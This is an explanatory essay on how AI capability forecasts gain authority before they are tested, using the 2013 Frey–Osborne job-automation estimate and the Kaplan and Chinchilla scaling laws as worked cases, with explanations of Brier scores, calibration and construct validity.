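# How AI capability forecasts gain authority before they are validated

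## What it takes to validate a forecast, and how to tell that one is trusted

A capability forecast predicts what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when or with how much computing power. Some forecasts cover one skill, such as solving mathematics problems. Others cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Governments, companies and investors plan around these forecasts, often years before anyone can learn whether they were right.

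Developers train an AI system by running an algorithm that adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a program until the program does well on example data, rather than by writing a rule for every task. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the system's compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the growth of compute for leading systems at roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Even at the lower rate, compute grows about a thousandfold in five years.

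Researchers measure what a system can do, rather than the compute that went into it, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score successive systems. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, close to the 90 percent or so that human experts score. After that, the best systems all scored in the high 80s, so their scores hardly distinguished them.

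Forecasters turn measurements like these into predictions in three ways. They can fit a curve to past measurements and extend it beyond the last data point, as with METR's time-horizon trend, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. They can run a simulation that calculates when human-level AI would arrive, given assumptions about spending, chip prices and the compute such a system would need. Or they can collect judgments, by surveying experts or by running platforms where many people post probabilities and earn points for accuracy. The curves and simulations are forecasting models, meaning explicit formulas or programs that turn assumptions and data into a prediction. They are distinct from the AI systems they make predictions about, which AI researchers also call "models".

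### Four tests

People who call a forecast "validated" may mean any of four quite different things.

People who call a forecast validated may mean only that it fits past data. This is the easiest test to pass, because the modeller has already seen the data and can adjust the model until it matches. The test rules out some bad models, but passing it gives little assurance about the future. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) gives two reasons. An input error too small to matter over the years on record can grow large over a longer span, and the conditions that produced the record can change.

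An out-of-sample test is harder to pass. Someone fixes the model, waits, and compares its predictions with data that arrived afterwards. Hydrologists have done this with groundwater models, some of which had matched the historical record well. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such studies, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some modellers try to get the same assurance without waiting, by holding back part of their data and checking the model against it. But when the model does badly, they usually adjust it again, and the held-back data become part of the fit.

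AI forecasting has had some proper tests of this kind over short periods. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the scores AI systems later achieved. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and experienced generalist forecasters underestimated the result on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, which fell far into the upper tail of their distributions. So untested forecasts don't always overestimate progress.

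Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them should happen. Earth scientists use the same word for adjusting a model to fit past data, which is almost the opposite of testing it. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained 7 percent of the time when forecasters had put the chance below 20 percent, which is consistent with their forecasts, but only half the time when they had put it at 80 percent or more.

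Brier's paper is better known for a score that puts a number on such errors. Take the stated probability *f*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all *n* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Suppose a bold forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9, a cautious one gives it 0.6, and it does not happen. The bold forecaster scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and the cautious one (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. Had the event happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16. A bold forecast scores better when it is right, but exaggerating the probability worsens the average score. If the true chance is 0.6, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6. Brier's original version adds the errors for both outcomes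 ("rain" and "no rain"), so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

A score also has to be compared with a baseline. In a worked example of ten forecasts, Brier gives a forecaster's score as 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who said "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished wet days from dry ones. Judging forecasts this way requires many of them. If an event forecast at 90 percent doesn't happen, the forecast may have been bad, or this may have been the one time in ten, and a single event can't show which.

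Construct validity is whether a measure captures what people take it to measure. A forecaster can predict a benchmark score exactly and still be wrong about the ability behind it. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time, which suggests the exam may have been in its training data. Surveys have a similar problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the central estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound like nearly the same thing.

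### Confirmation, and adequacy for a purpose

Oreskes and colleagues would object to the word "validated" in most of these uses. They argue on logical grounds that a model can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where every term has a fixed meaning and nothing outside the system can affect the result. Groundwater, rock and climate are open systems. Modellers know the inputs incompletely, and their measurements already rest on assumptions.

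The paper illustrates this with a person who promises to stay at home and revise a manuscript if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because there has been a death in the family. The promise was incomplete rather than false. Similarly, a failed prediction does not show which part of a model is at fault. If the visitor instead found the person at home working and concluded that it must be raining, that would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Inferring that a model is true because it matches the data is the same mistake. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel out, making a faulty model look correct.

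A successful prediction provides partial confirmation, which grows with the number and variety of successes. Testing a model against outcomes that nobody used to build it, which is validation in a modest sense, provides this kind of confirmation. Oreskes and colleagues worried about the stronger words because regulators wanted them. In 1986 a US appeals court had ruled against the government for setting power-plant emission limits with a computer model whose reliability it had not tried to determine. Oreskes and colleagues also say in passing that "artificial intelligence models" probably cannot be verified either. They did not have forecasts of AI progress in mind, but the point applies to those at least as well, because the system being forecast includes budgets, laws, chip factories and researchers who read the forecasts.

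Parker (2020), a philosopher of science, accepts much of this in *Model Evaluation* but thinks that it does not go far enough. Modellers simplify on purpose, so they usually know from the outset that a model is false, and trying to confirm it as a whole makes little sense. A person who hears that data have "confirmed the model" may also trust it for the very results that its simplifications make unreliable. Parker proposes testing a narrower claim, that the model is adequate for a stated purpose. Her example is a simulation of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane, used to predict whether the water at certain places on the US coast will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. The claim also covers who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. In this case, trained forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use it, following their usual method, in a climate like today's.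 The model is adequate for that purpose if they would very likely get the answer right in such uses, even if it is wrong in other ways.

An evaluator can test a model directly by checking how it performs in a sample of its intended uses. Often this isn't feasible, as with a model of radioactive dispersal that could only be tested directly after a breach at a nuclear reactor. The evaluator can still check how well the model reproduces the spread of other materials in other places, but this gives weaker support if, say, the test sites are flat and the land around the reactor is hilly. AGI forecasts pose the same problem. Evaluators can check benchmark forecasts that come due within a year or two, but these give weaker support for AGI forecasts because predicting benchmark results differs from predicting AGI.

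Oreskes and colleagues had already encountered an early form of this idea in plans for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The planners asked only that a model be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this begs the question of whether the regulations are adequate. Their objection is fair whenever the people who need a model to pass also choose its purpose. But it does not show that a model can be good regardless of purpose, and Parker's approach is more useful for capability forecasts, because a forecast that is good enough to justify hiring a team to test AI systems may be much too weak to justify a number in a statute.

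### The signs of standing

A forecast can have authority without having passed any of these tests. It has authority to the degree that other people use it as a premise without checking it. Nobody can measure this directly, but there are observable signs of it.

Trust in a forecast is easiest to see in official reports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and drew on scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe possible futures. Budgets are more ambiguous evidence. Sarma and colleagues treat the more than $300 billion a year that large technology firms spend on AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast, but note that a firm may spend simply because it fears falling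 behind a rival. Rules show reliance more clearly, as when a legislature sets a compute threshold above which a developer has extra duties.

The last trace is harder to identify: a forecast can become the default number in a debate, so that anyone who uses a different one has to justify it. Sarma and colleagues say that Biological Anchors, a 2020 simulation of when AI might transform the economy, is shaping expectations in research, industry and government, but that nobody has systematically replicated it.

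A citation is weak evidence that a forecast is trusted, since authors also cite forecasts to criticize them. The clearest evidence is a plan, a sum of money or a legal clause that would have to change if the forecasters withdrew their number.

### How far anyone has tested forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of AGI have hardly been validated at all, according to Sarma and colleagues. As of early 2026, none had resolved because AGI had not happened, so no forecaster had a track record on it. In an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Some forecasters are well calibrated on short, precise questions, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to vague questions about distant events. Independent teams have rarely tried to reproduce the influential simulations to check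 for coding errors or see how the results change under other assumptions.

The RAND paper ranks the available signals by robustness. Compute trends, capital investment and the general drift of forecasts towards earlier dates rate high. The continuation of scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate compute to an AI system's prediction error, rates medium. Specific dates and forecasts of economic impact rate low.

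These ratings assess how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict when AGI will arrive. Even the independence is debatable for the drift towards earlier dates. The authors rate that signal as high partly because surveys, prediction markets and simulations all show it, yet they also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. The review is not systematic, and language models drafted most of its text for people to check and revise. It is a reasonable overview of the field, and it rates specific dates low because of its clearest evidence, the lack of a track record for such forecasts.

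### The case for acting anyway

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for AGI without waiting for experts to agree on these forecasts. Defence planners, they argue, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They pick contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding, and work out responses. Experts may go on disagreeing about AGI until it either arrives or plainly fails to, so "waiting for consensus is not a strategy." Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

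Officials who disagree about the probability of a loss can sometimes still agree on a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 5 percent, so an official who believes 10 percent and another who believes 60 percent can both approve it. If the precaution costs 8 units, the break-even point rises to 40 percent, so the two officials disagree about whether to take it and the quality of the forecast matters a great deal.

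The RAND paper acknowledges that money spent on a speculative scenario is not available for present problems, that compliance costs can favour large firms over small ones, and that the appeal to catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending. It recommends measures that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and the capacity to test AI systems, and it would tie security measures to abilities that systems have shown. This is a good argument for treating an untested forecast as a scenario. It does not support predicting a particular year, because a contingency plan only assumes that something could happen.

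### Five questions to ask of a forecast

The same questions apply to an estimate of automatable jobs from 2013 and to a compute threshold in a law of 2026.

1. How did the forecasters make it? A trend, a simulation and a survey go wrong in different ways.
2. Which of the four tests had it passed when it was published?
3. Who used it, and for what purpose?
4. What became of its stated uncertainty when other people repeated it?
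5. How did it do when someone tested it, if anyone has?

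## The 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US jobs could be automated

In September 2013, *The Future of Employment*, by the University of Oxford economist Frey and machine-learning researcher Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Within three years the estimate had reached the White House, the World Bank and the Bank of England, although nobody had compared it with actual job losses from automation.

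### How they got the number

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities each occupation requires. They merged some entries to match the employment statistics and dropped those with missing data, which left 702 occupations covering about 97 percent of US employment.

They and a group of machine-learning researchers then labelled 70 of these by hand, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read each job description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks, assuming enough data was available. They gave the occupation a 1 if it could and a 0 if it couldn't. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants were among the 37 that got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and plumbers got a 0.

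To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O*NET variables for work that they expected machines to find hard for another decade or two:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and working in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

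They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, to predict the 1s and 0s from these nine variables. It calculates a number *f* for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 0.7. Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was above 0.7 and counted all its workers. Using employment figures for 2010, they put 47 percent of workers at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

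The 47 percent estimate depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. The cut-off used was 0.7, but nothing in the method favours that value over 0.5 or 0.9. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated the estimate with slightly different employment data and found that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64 percent of workers at high risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 only 31 percent.

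### What the classifier's accuracy measured

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times and got an average AUC of 0.894, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means that if you pick one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the classifier gives the first a higher probability of being automatable about 89 percent of the time.

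But the labels used to score the classifier were the researchers' own opinions. The score shows that these labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine variables. If the researchers had all overrated robots in the same way, the classifier would have learned the mistake and scored just as well. In the previous section's terms, the test did not establish construct validity, and it used no data about later automation. Frey and Osborne used a separate symbol for whether an occupation is truly automatable, which "can be judged only once an occupation is computerised." Yet they introduced their next step with the words "having validated our approach". The University of Oxford's case study on the paper's influence, *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, more cautiously called the results "at least self-consistent".

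The labels are open to question. Coelli and Borland point out that O*NET's task list for accountants and auditors includes interviewing workers, advising managers and designing accounting systems, which is hard to reconcile with full automation. They also object to the assumption that data would be available, since collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Another objection is that the predicted probability of automation rises, on average, with the dexterity a job needs, although Frey and Osborne had called dexterity an obstacle. I give this less weight because manual jobs also tend to need less originality and persuasion, which could explain the correlation.

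The classifier's estimates sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* lists several cases, including surveyors, who were labelled automatable but given a 38 percent probability of automation, and waiters, who were labelled not automatable but given 94 percent. Osborne and Frey presented the waiters result as a success for the algorithm in their 2018 reply to critics, *Automation and the future of work*, because a restaurant chain without waiters had since opened. One chain is weak evidence about an occupation. Without outside data, nobody can tell whether the classifier was correcting a bad label or making a mistake.

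### From "could" to "will"

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Their estimate left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." In their 2018 reply, they said the study "wasn't even a prediction."

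Readers had some reason to take the 2013 paper as a forecast. It describes its probabilities as "a rough timeline" on which high-scoring occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". It also predicts a first wave of automation that would replace most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff.

Official bodies soon built on the scores. In November 2015 Andy Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, told Britain's trade unions in a speech published as *Labour's Share* that up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American ones could be at risk. Unlike Frey and Osborne, the Bank multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it and added up the results, so 100 workers with a 20 percent probability contributed 20 jobs to the total. The 15 million came to nearly half of all British jobs, although only about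 a third were in the Bank's own high-risk group. Haldane added that such projections "may be far too pessimistic", since rising incomes had always created new work.

The press mostly dropped that part. On the day of the speech, Chu (2015) still wrote of jobs "at risk" in *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England*. A year later, after the Bank's governor had repeated the figure, a Daily Mail headline said robots were set "to steal 15M of your jobs" (Full Fact, *Robots and the future of your job*).

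In the United States, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers matched the scores to wages in its 2016 annual report. The median automation probability was 83 percent for occupations paying under $20 an hour, 31 percent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent for those paying more, according to slides hosted by the National Academies. The Council concluded that displaced workers would need training. Comparing low-paid and high-paid jobs was one of the more defensible uses of the paper, because the comparison doesn't depend on the 0.7 cut-off, though it still depends on the labels. In December the White House cited the research again in a report on AI and the economy, and the authors' own institution, the Oxford Martin School (2016), announced the citation as news.

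The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* extended the method to developing countries and found two-thirds of jobs susceptible to automation, though low wages and slow adoption would soften the effect. Other researchers applied the American scores to their own countries and got 35 percent for Finland and 59 percent for Germany. These studies all relied on the same 70 labels, so they did not independently confirm the original estimate. Their totals differed only because the countries had different mixes of occupations.

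A BBC web page where people could look up their own job's risk of automation brought the figures to the public, with 1.3 million views on its first day in 2015. By August 2020 the paper had 7,625 citations. Figures like 47 percent, or 95 percent for an accountant, may also have sounded more expert than a vague warning.

Even careful writers made the time frame sound more definite. Coelli and Borland, among the paper's strongest critics, summarize it as putting jobs at high risk "in the next 10 to 20 years", omitting the paper's "unspecified" and "perhaps". The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) called the result "a startling prediction", a year after the paper's authors had denied that it was a prediction.

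### Why others got 9 and 14 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that only 9 percent of US jobs were highly automatable. They objected to treating everyone in an occupation alike, since two people with the same job title may do different work. They used an international survey in which individual workers report their tasks, estimated how those tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's scores, and then predicted a score for each worker. They kept the cut-off at 70 percent.

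Two of their examples show how this can change an estimate. Bookkeeping clerks have a score of 98 percent, but only 24 percent of them do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople have a score of 92 percent, and only 4 percent of them work without either. In a hypothetical town with 100 bookkeeping clerks, 100 salespeople and 200 nurses, whom the Oxford group had labelled not automatable, classifying whole occupations puts 200 of the 400 workers at high risk, or 50 percent. Counting only the clerks and salespeople who work without either group work or face-to-face contact gives 24 + 4 = 28 workers, or 7 percent. This calculation is cruder than what Arntz and colleagues did, and some contact with customers doesn't make a job safe. But it shows how a label for an occupation can cover many people whose work doesn't fit it.

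However, this may not be the main reason for the 9 percent estimate. Coelli and Borland argue that most of the gap comes from the survey's coarse data, which sort workers into only 39 occupational groups. Suppose one group contains two equally large occupations, with scores of 95 and 35 percent. If the data don't separate them, the model gives every worker in the group about 65 percent, which is below the cut-off. The workers who would have scored 95 percent then drop out of the high-risk count without any new evidence about their jobs.

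Osborne and Frey also objected that the Mannheim model used workers' sex, education and income, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would seem safer from self-driving cars than a male colleague without one. They doubted that tasks vary so much within an occupation, and expected firms to simplify the work to suit the machines. Farm labourers did different tasks on different soils in 1900, but nearly all of them in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor.

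*Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018), an OECD paper, addressed some of these objections. It used finer occupational groups and, according to Osborne and Frey, left out the demographic variables. It estimated that 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries were highly automatable. *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (IZA World of Labor, 2018) put this at over 66 million workers. Another 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, so a cut-off of 50 percent would have raised the estimate to 46 percent, close to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

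A news headline also presented the OECD's estimate as fact. Robotics and Automation News titled its 2018 article *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs*, but the article quotes an OECD director calling the estimates "subject to considerable uncertainty".

Osborne and Frey argued that their model was preferable because it was better at predicting labels hidden from it. That is a fair way to compare models of the labels, but as they noted, their 70 labels were the only data on automatability in any of the three studies. The dispute over 9, 14 and 47 percent was therefore mostly about how to extrapolate one workshop's opinions to the whole workforce.

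### What happened to employment

Coelli and Borland examined 701 US occupations to test whether employment had grown more slowly between 2013 and 2018 in those with higher scores. They did not test whether 47 percent of jobs had disappeared, which would have been unfair to a study of technical potential.

Over the five years, employment in an occupation with an automation probability of 1 grew by about 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the probabilities explained only about 2 percent of the variation in growth, and employment in the high-risk occupations still rose by around 7 percent. The number of personal care aides, whose job was rated high-risk, went from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

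Economists already sorted jobs in a simpler way, by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive. Once Coelli and Borland took these categories into account, the 6.6 points shrank to 2.7, which could easily be chance. Routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical work, had grown by about 1 percent and the other groups by 11 or 12 percent. This suggests that a forecaster in 2013 could have done nearly as well without the scores, though the two measures overlap too much to prove that the scores contained nothing new.

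*Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the US technology think tank ITIF, cites weak productivity growth since 2013 as evidence that the predicted automation hadn't happened. That is a reasonable argument against fast adoption, but it can't refute a claim about what machines could do, and the estimate's horizon of "a decade or two" runs until 2033. This cautious wording made the estimate very hard to prove wrong.

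### Exposure scores for language models

Frey and Osborne had expected creative work to stay beyond computers for decades, and noted that computers struggled with social interaction even in plain text. Language models upset both expectations. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues scored jobs again, this time for exposure to these models. They counted a task as "exposed" if a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. By this measure, about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half.

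These scores avoid one weakness of the 2013 method, because people and a language model labelled individual tasks rather than whole occupations. But the labels are still judgments about capability. If the technology halves the time a worker's tasks take, an employer might cut the job or hire more people to do it. The scores also don't include a forecast of how fast firms would adopt the technology.

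The early evidence on employment is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to follow workers in occupations with different exposure scores. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Also in 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole and very little change in the share of workers in highly exposed jobs.

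Both findings can be true, since young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. The payroll study supports exposure scores more than Coelli and Borland's findings supported the 2013 scores, but interest rates also rose in 2022 and technology firms cut back on hiring, so some of the decline may have other causes. The same score was associated with falling employment for one age group and stable or rising employment for another, so it is a poor guide to how many jobs will be lost.

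## Scaling laws for language models

Developers of language models can extrapolate from measurements, whereas Frey and Osborne had only 70 opinions. They can train a series of small systems, record how well each one predicts text, fit a curve, and extend it to a system they haven't built yet. They call these curves scaling laws. Some of the predictions have been very accurate. But the first widely used advice drawn from a scaling law was wrong, and several of the largest AI developers roughly followed it for about two years when building their systems.

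### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, where tokens are words or fragments of words. To score the model, developers take the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next and calculate −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. The average of these values over a large body of text is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

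The numbers that training adjusts are the system's parameters. If a system has *N* parameters and trains on *D* tokens, the compute *C* is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For each training token, a language model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of six. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

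A developer with a fixed computing budget who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the training data. A model that is too small can't capture all the patterns in the text, and one trained on too little data ends up with badly set parameters. The best size is in between. Developers can usually afford only one training run at the largest scale, so they have to estimate the best size from smaller runs.

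### The 2020 rule

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained systems with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion. When they spent compute in the best way they could find, the loss followed a power law:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same amount. Here, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The loss falls steadily, but halving it would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude. Varying the system's shape, such as its number of layers, over a wide range changed the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, because the loss cannot reach zero, but they had not yet seen any sign of it.

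They also worked out how to divide a growing budget between parameters and data:

*N* ∝ *C*^0.73 and *D* ∝ *C*^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 5.4 times as many parameters (10^0.73) but only about 1.9 times as much data (10^0.27). Developers should therefore train very large models and stop well before the loss levels off.

OpenAI acted on this rule almost at once. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, wrote that they had used the analysis to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. OpenAI's reliance on the rule was of the strong kind, because a different rule would have led to a different GPT-3. It was also a long extrapolation, since GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model used to derive the rule.

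Other developers then built on GPT-3. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) listed the largest systems of the time and their own new system, Chinchilla. The last column gives the number of tokens per parameter for each system.

| System | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
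| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Kaplan's rule doesn't explain all of this. MT-NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, so under the rule it should have been trained on about 1.5 times as much data, or some 450 billion tokens. Its developers used 270 billion. Some of them seem to have accepted the 2020 paper's idea that size matters most without applying its formula.

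### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more data so that total compute stayed the same. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. They fitted power laws to the nine best results and found that the best number of parameters grew as *C*^0.49 and the best amount of data as *C*^0.51, where *C* is compute.

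Two other methods gave similar answers. In one of them, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Minimizing *L* while holding 6*ND* constant makes *N* grow as *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* as *C*^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5. The fitted values were close to each other, so the exponents were 0.46 for *N* and 0.54 for *D*.

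With the fitted values (*A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), a shortage of parameters adds 0.05 to the predicted loss of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter system, and a shortage of data adds 0.25. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla's predicted loss is therefore 0.06 lower, though it is smaller and used about the same compute.

Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the compute calls for 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data. The gap between this rule and Kaplan's widens as compute budgets grow. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended number of parameters grows about 155 times under Kaplan's rule and about 32 times under the Chinchilla rule.

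DeepMind then tested the new rule, which implied that the compute used to train Gopher should go to a model about a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam, over 7 points more than Gopher. It also beat GPT-3 and MT-NLG, and its smaller size meant it took less compute to run.

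DeepMind's comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher was a demanding out-of-sample test, because Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets in the smaller experiments. But it compared only two sizes, so it showed that 70 billion parameters were better than 280 billion without establishing that 70 billion was best. The fitted formula had put the best size at 40 billion, and DeepMind did not report training a model that size.

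The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now deliberately ignore it because it only minimizes the loss for a given training budget. A company that will run a system billions of times may prefer a smaller one trained for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The Chinchilla rule remains adequate, in Parker's sense, for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, but Meta had a different purpose.

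### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 rule to how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and much of the improvement comes near the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length. Partway through a long schedule, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly attributes the rule to early training results rather than finished runs.

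Later work points mostly to other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, because the curves looked cleaner without it. The table is a small fraction of a large model's parameters but a substantial fraction of a small model's.

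Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With that vocabulary, a system that has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers has about 85 million parameters, plus 39 million in the embedding table, which stores those numbers for every token. A system with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token has 1.47 billion, plus 80 million in the table. The larger system is about 17 times as big as the smaller one if the table is left out, but less than 13 times as big if it is included. Leaving out the table therefore exaggerates how fast size grows, especially among the small systems that Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained.

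*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's rule and then changed the set-up step by step until it produced the Chinchilla rule. The paper identified three causes of the difference. The first was that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the computation in the system's last layer, which is closely related to the embedding problem. The second was that their training settings suited some sizes better than others. The third was the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate is still rising. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warm-up steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in all. By the 20-to-1 rule, a system with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so its training should have ended long before the warm-up did. The long warm-up made small systems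 appear to need more data than they did, so the need for data appeared to grow more slowly with system size.

Porian and colleagues also found that the learning-rate schedule wasn't essential to the Chinchilla result. So Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule but were probably wrong about the main reason it had failed.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from the published charts and refitted DeepMind's scaling formula to it. The original fit matched the data poorly and disagreed with DeepMind's other two methods. Its uncertainty intervals were also implausibly narrow, with the parameter exponent placed between 0.454 and 0.455. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably used fewer than 500.

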